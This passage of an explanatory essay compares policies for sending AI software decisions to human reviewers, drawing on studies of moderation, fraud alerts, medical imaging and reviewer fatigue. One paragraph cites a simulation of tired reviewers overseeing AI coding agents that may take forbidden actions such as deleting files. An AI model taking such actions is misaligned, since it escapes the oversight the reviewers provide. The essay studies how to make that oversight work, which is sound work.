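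Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers. Counting the original, the learned model had a lower cost than the confidence rule for six of the 13. It also cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566 for a deliberately overconfident version of the software. But using the same data to recalibrate the software's confidence, separately for its two answers, gave about the same average cost as the learned model. Most of the learned model's benefit therefore seems to come from correcting the probabilities rather than from the extra signals.

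The ranking of policies also changed with the share of days reviewed. With that share held equal across policies, one method was best at 5% to 10%, the confidence rule at 15% to 20%, and a third method at 30% to 50%. When the penalty for a miss was 5 units instead of 100, the learned policy had a slightly higher loss than the software alone (0.275 compared with 0.268).

### Imperfect reviewers and unfamiliar rivers

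Yu and colleagues then simulated reviewers who made random mistakes. Under the learned policy, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Both results fit the predicted break-even point of 93.05%, the software's own accuracy on the days it escalated.

When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, using them lowered both accuracy and cost compared with the software alone. A policy that allowed for their mistakes sent them 36.8% of days instead of 44.0%, which reduced the cost from 1.994 to 1.563 a day. Overall accuracy with review was 84.2%, compared with 92.7% for the software alone, but the software alone had a higher cost, 2.63 a day, because even poor reviewers caught many of its misses. With reviewers this unreliable, the better choice was to use none and change the software's threshold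 to make it more cautious, which would have had a much lower cost of 0.596 a day.

The researchers also applied the software, without retraining, to ten other measuring stations, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. A safety check compared each day's conditions with the training data and raised the estimated risk if they looked unfamiliar. It flagged every day at every station, so the policy amounted to reviewing everything, at a loss of 1 unit a day. This was the lowest loss of any policy at eight of the ten stations. The confidence rule escalated only 8% to 36% of days and never had the lowest loss, because the software's confidence stayed high even when it was wrong.

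An organisation can review everything only if it has enough reviewers. When the researchers fixed the share of days reviewed, the learned model and the confidence rule performed almost identically on the new rivers. With half of the days reviewed by people who were right 95% of the time, the model's cost was 1.773 and the rule's was 1.778, compared with 1.865 for the software alone. The check could detect that the risk estimates were unreliable but couldn't show which days most needed review. An organisation that has unreliable estimates and can't review every day would do better to review a random sample first and recalibrate.

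The study covers one fairly easy prediction task. A simple model that used only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than the software. The penalties the study assigns to errors are also illustrative, not measurements of how a missed warm day affects salmon.

### Choosing what a hybrid score multiplies

A hybrid score can include repairability as well as the chance and harm of an error. Park and colleagues compared a queue based on risk alone with one that also used repairability and severity. The hybrid queue left fewer wrong answers exposed after possible repairs (71.6%, compared with 88.1%) but more of the severity-weighted error unreviewed (67%, compared with 55%).

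Both results can be true because of the scores the researchers gave each type of error. The last two columns show what share of each type the second queue reviewed in one run, and how many of those errors could be repaired from the source documents alone.

| Type of error | Repairability | Severity | Product | Reviewed | Repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 93% | 60 of 60 |
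| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 22% | 32 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 38% | 0 of 120 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 0 of 60 |

Wrong numbers were among the least severe errors, but they were the easiest to repair and had the highest product of severity and repairability. Wrong conclusions were three times as severe but ranked lower in the queue because they were hard to repair. The ranking relied on a guess at each error's type, so the errors selected followed the product only roughly. Much of the budget still went to minor, easily fixed errors.

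Each of the two measures leaves out a factor that harm averted includes. The first counts repaired errors without weighting them by severity. The second adds up the severity of unreviewed errors, whether or not a review could have repaired them. Multiplying severity by successful repair ranks the second queue above the risk-only queue. On average, the second queue contained about 102 repairable errors, each with a severity of at least 1, so repairing them would remove at least 102 units of harm. The risk-only queue contained about 43, none with a severity above 2, so repairing them would remove at most 86.

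That conclusion holds only if repair is the sole way to prevent harm. If reviewers could also withhold an answer they knew to be wrong but couldn't fix, every wrong answer they opened would count towards harm averted. The risk-only queue would then avert more harm, because it covered 45% of the severity-weighted error and the second queue only 33%. A repairability factor therefore suits reviewers who have to correct answers, but not moderators who can remove a post.

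Ranking by severity without considering repairability can fail just as badly when the goal is repair. Park and colleagues included a benchmark that took the answers known to be wrong and ranked them by severity alone. It left 97.7% of wrong answers exposed after repairs, because it selected answers with wrong conclusions first and none of those could be repaired using the documents.

The two aims don't always conflict. In a smaller test on 200 answers, a language model estimated the risk. Multiplying its estimates by repairability and severity reduced the exposed errors from 75% to 72%, and the severity-weighted error left unreviewed from 69% to 64%. In the main test, however, the second queue's advantage depended on the scores the researchers chose. Repairability was the product of two ratings, one for whether the evidence was available and one for whether the correction was clear. When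 the researchers raised both ratings by 0.2, the share of errors exposed after repair rose to 88.8%, slightly worse than for risk alone.

### One price for every error

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, included the cost of reviewer time in a test of content moderation. They multiplied review time by an hourly wage, and estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business might lose. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. They then trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong, based on the language model's output probabilities, its stated confidence, and any statement that the evidence or the rules were unclear.

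With GPT-4o mini moderating about 900 text cases, the new method sent 148 to review, while the best simple confidence score sent 331. At these prices, a review is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds 64%. The published scores imply that the model was wrong on roughly 70% of the 148 cases, but on only about a third of the 331. The new method's reviews therefore saved about as much as they cost, while the simple score's reviews cost much more than they saved.

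The reported dollar figures make the saving look much larger. Bachar and colleagues give a cost of $38 for their method, $132 for the simple score and $127 for never using reviewers. At the stated prices, 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. For each error that reviewers catch, the formula subtracts the avoided loss twice. If it is subtracted only once, the method costs roughly $120, close to the cost of no review, and the simple score costs more than $200. The method is still clearly better than the simple score, but the case for using reviewers at all is much weaker than it appears from the reported figures.

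Results were less consistent on a second dataset of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the new method cut escalations from 90 to 20 and lowered the reported cost. For three of the nine language models, its cost was no lower than that of the best simple score.

The study assigns every error the same cost, which is the condition under which uncertainty-based routing is best. The text dataset includes threats, self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and missing one of these posts costs the same as wrongly flagging a joke. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with severity. If a missed threat cost 100 times as much as an average error, review would break even at a 0.64% chance of error, and even confident decisions about possible threats would belong in the review queue.

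### Limits on each analyst's workload

These tests treat reviewers as interchangeable, but catch rates differ from person to person, and the best reviewer can't take every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) addressed this in an earlier study of fraud alerts, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They used synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, and divided the alerts about equally among nine simulated analysts and one classifier. Their method predicted how likely each analyst was to be right about each alert, then searched for the assignment of the whole batch that would minimise the cost of errors.

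In one of the main settings, a false alarm counted about one-eighteenth as much as a missed fraud. Using the classifier for every alert produced a loss of 4.58 units per 100 alerts, compared with 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random to the team. An existing method that gave each alert to the best analyst still available had a loss of 3.63. Planning the whole batch together reduced this to 3.40, and the average reduction across six settings was 8.4%.

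The gain again depended on the estimates. In the two settings with the lowest penalty for false alarms, the predictions of when analysts would be right were worse than chance, and in one of these settings the method did no better than random assignment.

This test is more informative about who should review a case than about which cases to escalate, because about nine in ten alerts went to a person under every policy. Alves and colleagues warn that if a policy sends one analyst the hardest cases, that analyst will seem to perform worse than colleagues with easier ones. The same distortion affects deferral accuracy. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

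### Simulated reviewers, chosen costs and equal review times

Labels remove one source of uncertainty from these tests, but each test still uses assumed values for some of the other quantities in the harm formula.

| Test | Reviewers | Cost of an error | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Recorded answers of five radiologists | Chosen ratios | Same for every image |
| River temperature | Simulated | Chosen, by kind of error | Same for every day |
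| Financial and scientific answers | None; fixed rules for repairs | Chosen, by type of error | Same for every answer |
| Content moderation | Always right | Estimated lost business, same for every error | Priced, but same for every case |
| Fraud alerts | Nine simulated analysts | Chosen, by kind of error | Limits on cases, not hours |

Uncertainty-based routing probably performs better with simulated reviewers than it would with real ones. The river study's simulated reviewers were equally likely to be wrong on every day, but real reviewers may struggle with the same cases as the software. If so, real reviewers' catch rate would be lowest on the cases that uncertainty-based routing sends them. The simulated fraud analysts were more realistic in this respect, since their chance of error depended on the details of the application.

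The relative weights researchers give to different errors can determine the result in advance. In the chest X-ray test, review of the same images by the same radiologists had a large benefit or almost none, depending only on which error was treated as worse. A published comparison is therefore useful to an organisation only if the organisation weights errors similarly or the researchers tested a wide range of weights.

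Evaluations often assume that every case takes the same time to review. *PairAudit* (2026), which ranks cases for review when new data differ from the training data, explicitly assumes that every case takes the same effort to review, and aims to correct as many errors as possible within a fixed number of cases. Assuming equal review times can exaggerate the benefit of hybrid routing if uncertain, high-stakes cases take longest, as they do in the worked example. The workplace-inspection lottery and the MASAI trial measured real outcomes, but they also counted inspections and readings instead of hours.

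An organisation can run a more relevant comparison on its own records if it has audited a random sample of cases and timed the reviews. It would rank the audited cases by uncertainty, by stakes and by the hybrid score, then work down each ranking until the recorded review times add up to the same number of hours. For each ranking, it would then add up the harm averted by the errors reviewers corrected in those hours. Because the result depends on the organisation's harm scale, it should repeat the calculation with different harm figures to see whether the same ranking still averts the most harm.

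## Choosing the harm scale and the ways the measure can mislead

Every comparison so far depends on harm figures that somebody chose. In the worked example, an error in group C does 2,000 units of harm and an error in group B does 10. This assumes that a large scam and a wrongly removed comment can be measured on one scale, which many people would doubt.

### Harms without a common unit

*A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 52 people about how they judge the severity of online harm. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation, and 12 were ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted 20 cards, with labels such as "hate speech" and "animal abuse", from most to least severe and explained the order. The resulting framework has four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and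 eight dimensions that affect severity, including how many people a harm affects, how vulnerable they are, whether they had any choice, and how urgently someone needs to act.

Several of the findings make a single scale harder to defend. Participants disagreed about particular harms, often because of their own experience. One expert ranked the sale of hard drugs near the bottom because buyers know the risk, while a woman who belonged to groups for mothers of addicts ranked it as highly severe. Types of harm also compound, as when a financial loss leaves someone short of food. Adding up a separate score for each type could therefore miss part of the damage.

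Most participants ranked direct harm to individual children above coordinated attacks on many adults. A score that multiplies severity by the number of people affected can't reproduce that ranking unless it gives each child a very large weight. Scheuerman and colleagues say their framework is not meant to rank or quantify specific harms, so an organisation that turns it into numbers adds its own judgements.

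The best reply is that an organisation with a queue can't avoid such judgements. Ofcom imagines two posts awaiting review. One is very probably abusive hate speech and gets 100 views an hour. The other is less likely to break a rule and would do only moderate harm, but it gets 10,000 views an hour. Suppose the chances of a violation are 90% and 45%. Reviewing the hateful post first then averts more harm only if each view of it is more than 50 times as bad as a view of the other. A service that declines to estimate this ratio still has to review one post first, and in doing so it implicitly judges whether the ratio is above or below 50.

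Some people would say that no number of views of mildly harmful content could outweigh the abuse of a child. An organisation that agrees can review all suspected child abuse cases first and use harm averted per hour to allocate the remaining time. This works only if the categories reviewed first are small enough to leave reviewer time for other cases.

For everything else, one option is to express harm in money. A study of workplace inspections, for example, put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500. Using money lets readers compare review with other spending, but it suits refunds and injuries better than humiliation or lost speech, which have no obvious price.

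Another option is to report each type of harm separately. Facebook does this with its "prevalence" figures, which estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, while YouTube publishes one combined figure for all violations except spam. According to Ofcom, Facebook put bullying and harassment at about 0.08% of views in the second quarter of 2023, and YouTube put its combined figure at 0.08% to 0.10% in the first quarter. The two figures are similar even though Facebook's covers only one type of harm. A combined figure could also stay the same while threats of violence replaced insults.

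Reporting a separate figure for each type of harm avoids the need for a common unit, but the figures are enough to choose a policy only when one policy does at least as well as the other on every type. In 50 hours, reviewers correct 240 small errors and no large ones under the uncertainty policy, and about 19 large errors and no small ones under the hybrid policy, so someone still has to decide which result is better.

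### Tiers and the range of weights

Tiers such as low, moderate and high are easier to agree on than exact figures, but they only rank harms. To add up harm across tiers, an evaluator has to assign each tier a number. In the next table, errors in groups A and B are in the lowest tier, those in D are in the middle tier and those in C are in the top tier. The table shows the harm averted in 50 hours, in multiples of the harm from one small error.

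| Weights for small errors, D and C | Uncertainty | Stakes | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 240 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 240 | 38.4 | 44.8 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 240 | 86.4 | 76.8 |
| 1, 100, 200 (as in the worked example) | 240 | 1,920 | 2,240 |

Weights of 1, 3 and 9 shrink a 200-fold difference in harm to a ninefold one, which puts the uncertainty policy first. An evaluator who chose these weights because they seemed moderate would have decided the result without noticing.

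The evaluator can look for where the ranking changes instead of defending one set of weights. Based on the earlier break-even figures, the stakes policy ranks above the uncertainty policy when an error in C is more than 25 times as bad as a small one. People who disagree about whether the true ratio is 150 or 300 may well agree that it is above 25. They are less likely to agree on the choice between the stakes and hybrid policies, which depends on whether an error in C is more than 2.5 times as bad as one in D.

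In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) ran a test of this kind on AI models that answer questions about medical images. They sorted 41 types of question into three tiers of harm and compared three sets of weights for the tiers: equal weights, 1-2-4 and 1-3-9. For each way of scoring confidence, they calculated the largest share of the workload that the models could answer without review while keeping the error rate at or below 20%. They weighted both the share and the error rate by harm, and used the best threshold in hindsight.

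On SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays, the steepest weights cut this share from 34.6% to 19.9% for the best method and roughly halved it for the others. On a second dataset, GMAI-MMBench, the share rose slightly, from 10.9% to 12.4% for the best method. The results differ because the models were right on 79% of low-harm questions but only 43% of high-harm ones on SLAKE, while on GMAI-MMBench they did better on high-harm questions (50%) than on low-harm ones (38%). An organisation therefore can't assume that its software will be more reliable on either high-harm or low-harm cases.

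Yet the ranking of the confidence methods barely changed. On SLAKE, two neighbouring methods swapped places, but their results were too close to separate. The methods probably kept their order because they accepted a similar mix of answers. High-harm questions made up between 5% and 8% of the SLAKE answers that each method accepted, so heavier weights affected all the methods similarly. The policies in the worked example send reviewers to entirely different groups, so their ranking depends heavily on the weights. A stable ranking among confidence methods is therefore not evidence that a comparison of stakes-based and uncertainty-based routing would be equally stable.

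The harm tiers were themselves provisional. A language model drafted them and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician checked them.

### Who sets the weights

Different weights can make different policies win, so whoever sets the weights can choose the winner. A manager who wants to keep the uncertainty policy could adopt the 1-3-9 scale and describe it as strongly weighted towards serious harm. A company that pays for its own reviewers also benefits from weights that make a small team look sufficient.

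Fixing the weights before anyone sees the results removes the easiest form of manipulation. Medical researchers use the same safeguard. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, they decided in advance how large an increase in missed cancers they would have to rule out. The people who set the weights should also be asked to compare harms, not policies. A panel can fairly be asked how many wrongly removed comments are as bad as one successful scam if it doesn't know that the ranking of two policies changes at 25.

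Approval by a regulator or an independent panel would address the conflict of interest more directly. The disagreements that Scheuerman and colleagues recorded suggest that such a panel should include both professionals and people who have experienced the harms. Besides the weights, the panel would need to approve the list of harms and the grouping. Leaving a type of harm off the list gives it a weight of zero, and defining groups so that serious errors are averaged with trivial ones can hide the serious ones just as well.

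Publishing exact weights could help people who want to avoid review. A service could give the full scale to its regulator and publish only the tiers and the points at which the ranking of policies changes. It will also need to revise the scale when new harms appear. If it doubled the weight of errors in group C, the stakes policy's figure would rise from 384 to 768 units an hour without any change in what reviewers did. A service that changes its weights should therefore recalculate earlier results, so that readers can tell whether a change in the figure comes from the new scale or from better review.

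### Haste and slow cases

Review time is in the denominator, so reviewers can appear to improve by hurrying. Suppose reviewers in group D cut their review time from 20 minutes to 10, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 30%. They would avert 360 units an hour, a quarter less than before. But an evaluator who still assumed a catch rate of 80% would calculate 960 units and report that productivity had doubled.

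The error comes from using an outdated catch rate. With a current rate, the formula correctly shows that the faster reviews are worse. An organisation that measures hourly yields therefore has to keep doing second readings, especially after review times change.

The measure is also a poor target for individual staff. A perfect reviewer in group B could avert at most 60 units an hour, while an average reviewer in group D averts 480. A bonus based on the hourly figure would reward people for being assigned to the right queue. Even if managers compared reviewers on randomly assigned cases, a speed target might encourage haste that would not show up in rereadings for months.

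People whose cases take longer have a more serious complaint. Suppose that 90 of the 900 cases in group C are in a language that few reviewers read, and each takes 15 minutes instead of five. Errors in these cases are as likely and as harmful as in the others, but an hour of review averts 128 units of harm instead of 384. Under the hybrid policy, reviewers would reach these cases only after about 101 hours, so with 50 hours they would never open one.

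The slowness in this example comes more from the organisation's staffing than from the cases. Ofcom notes that a service's speed in reviewing content from a particular country may depend on how many moderators have the right language skills or cultural knowledge. One remedy is to rank cases using the time a suitably qualified reviewer would need, and to use actual times only for planning shifts. If the organisation reviewed the slow cases in group C at the same rate as the others, it would avert about 21,300 units in 50 hours instead of 22,400, a 5% loss that it would recover by hiring someone who reads the language.

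### Small losses and people with little money

If an insurer measures harm in dollars, a wrongly refused claim for $2,000 counts ten times as much as one for $200. Richer customers tend to have larger claims, so reviewers would spend much of their time on those customers. But losing $200 may hurt a customer who earns $1,000 a month more than losing $2,000 hurts one who earns $20,000, because the first customer loses 20% of a month's income and the second loses 10%.

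Weighting losses by income would correct this, but many organisations don't know their customers' incomes and shouldn't collect them for this purpose alone. They could more crudely cap the amount that counts, or use tiers based on what a loss prevents someone from paying for. In interviews by Scheuerman and colleagues, 22 people treated vulnerability as a reason to judge a harm more severe, which gives some support for adding extra weight for vulnerable people.

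Small harms to many people stay at the bottom of the queue however many there are, because each case has a low value. The hybrid policy leaves all 900 errors in group B uncorrected, although together they do 9,000 units of harm. Ranking by value per hour is still right if the only remedy is to open cases one at a time. But frequent small errors often share a cause that someone can fix in the software. If one badly written rule causes 300 of the 900 errors, correcting it would avert 3,000 units of harm. At the marginal rate of 384 units an hour, that would be worth nearly eight hours of reviewers' time, even if the correction helped with only one batch. A random audit can find such patterns in groups that reviewers otherwise never open.

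An organisation can also guarantee each group a minimum rate of review. Reviewing 2% of the cases in groups A and B would take seven hours and reduce the hybrid policy's harm averted by about 2,500 units, or 11%. A minimum for groups of people, such as speakers of one language or residents of one region, can reduce it by much less, because reviewers can still choose the most valuable cases within each group.

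Reviewing the same share of each group's cases doesn't guarantee equal protection. If reviewers catch 80% of errors for one group and 40% for another, the second group gets half the benefit from the same number of reviews on otherwise similar cases. This is worth checking because review seemed to help men more than women in the chest X-ray data, though the difference was uncertain. Organisations should report the harm averted and the harm remaining for each group, not just the share of cases reviewed. Ofcom observed in 2023 that published figures gave little insight into how exposure to harmful content varied by age or other characteristics.

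### Review as a right

Some people are owed a review regardless of how much harm it is expected to avert. Someone who has lost an account or a benefit may have a right to an explanation and a hearing from a human reviewer, even if the decision was almost certainly correct. Measured by harm averted, such a hearing has no value unless it changes the outcome.

The law can also impose deadlines that don't depend on yield. Ofcom cites Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required services to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal content within seven days. A service under such a rule may have to review the oldest complaints first, even when reviewing newer ones would avert more harm.

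The simplest reply is to treat these reviews as an obligation and compare policies only on the hours that remain. Suppose that 200 people in group B have a right to review, that reviewing their cases takes ten hours, and that these cases are no more likely than others to contain errors. With the other 40 hours under the hybrid policy, reviewers would avert about 19,000 units in total, 15% less than without the obligation. The organisation can use that figure to work out how much extra reviewer time it needs to honour the right without neglecting other people. The figure doesn't show that the right is worth too little, because the harm scale doesn't include what the right protects.

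### Tired reviewers

The worked example also assumes that reviewers are as good at the end of a shift as at the beginning. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if they aren't:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *K*))

Here *n* is the number of cases the reviewer has checked and *K* is the number the reviewer can check before tiring. After *K* cases, reliability falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%.

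Suppose *K* is 25 and a reviewer spends five hours on group C, at 12 cases an hour. Average reliability over the shift is 79%, close to the example's usual catch rate, but it falls to 30% by the last case. The fifth hour averts about 197 units, roughly half the shift's hourly average. An organisation that knew only the average would overestimate the benefit of longer shifts. In group D, the same reviewer would check only 24 cases in eight hours and, according to the model, never tire. That seems doubtful, because a 20-minute review is probably more demanding than a five-minute one.

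Turan assumed the shape of this decline rather than measuring it in real reviewers. The simulation used 125 hand-labelled actions that AI coding agents might take, such as deleting files, and always treated allowing a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. The model therefore illustrates a risk, and its numbers shouldn't guide staffing.

One large study of reviewers at their ordinary work found no such decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed mammograms from 1.07 million women in England, which 360 experts had read at their own pace. Their cancer detection rate didn't change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also sped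 up, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55, so with detection unchanged they found about a third more cancers per hour.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, though false alarms also fell by 19%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop exercise in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases early in the morning but 71.7% late in the morning. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, describes an analysis of 2.9 million examinations that linked longer shifts and higher volumes to more major discrepancies.

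These results may be compatible. The English readers chose when to rest and worked in ordinary clinical conditions, whereas people in an exercise may behave differently, and a ten-hour shift is much longer than it takes to read 200 mammograms. Moderators who work to a quota may not resemble either group. An organisation would do best to measure its own reviewers' catch rates by time into the shift, while varying the order of some cases. If reviewers always start the day with group D, tiredness later in the shift could make group C look less worth reviewing than it is.

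Researchers have also built routing systems that allow for fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sends fewer cases to people as their workload grows. In a test on everyday photographs, it raised average accuracy across all levels of coverage by 5.0 percentage points over the best existing method when reviewers tired rapidly, but by only 0.8 points when they stayed sharp. Mou and colleagues route cases using the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers instead of workload, which requires someone to check those answers promptly. Both teams simulated the reviewers, so the benefit with real staff is unknown.

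A queue ordered by severity can also wear reviewers down by concentrating the most disturbing material. Participants in the study by Scheuerman and colleagues described live video of abuse as especially traumatic for moderators. An organisation should include this harm in its calculation, and it can reduce exposure by sharing out the worst cases or showing video in greyscale without sound.

### When people adapt to review

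Fraudsters can learn which cases reviewers open. Suppose a scammer replaces one advert that would do 2,000 units of harm with ten smaller ones that would do 200 each. If the chance of error and the review time stayed the same, an hour spent on the smaller adverts would avert 38.4 units, less than an hour in group B. Reviewers would move to other cases even though the scam was doing as much harm as before. Scoring linked adverts as one case would defeat this tactic if the service can detect the links. Honest users will also mark more reports "urgent" if doing so gets faster attention, and the label will become a worse guide to harm.

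Adaptation can also make successful review look useless. If scammers gave up on large adverts because reviewers caught so many, the measured yield of reviewers in group C would fall towards zero. An organisation that then stopped reviewing those adverts might see the scams return. To estimate the deterrent effect, it could randomly assign advertisers to different rates of review, let them learn from experience how often their adverts are checked, and compare the total harm each set causes, including harm from adverts that nobody reviewed.
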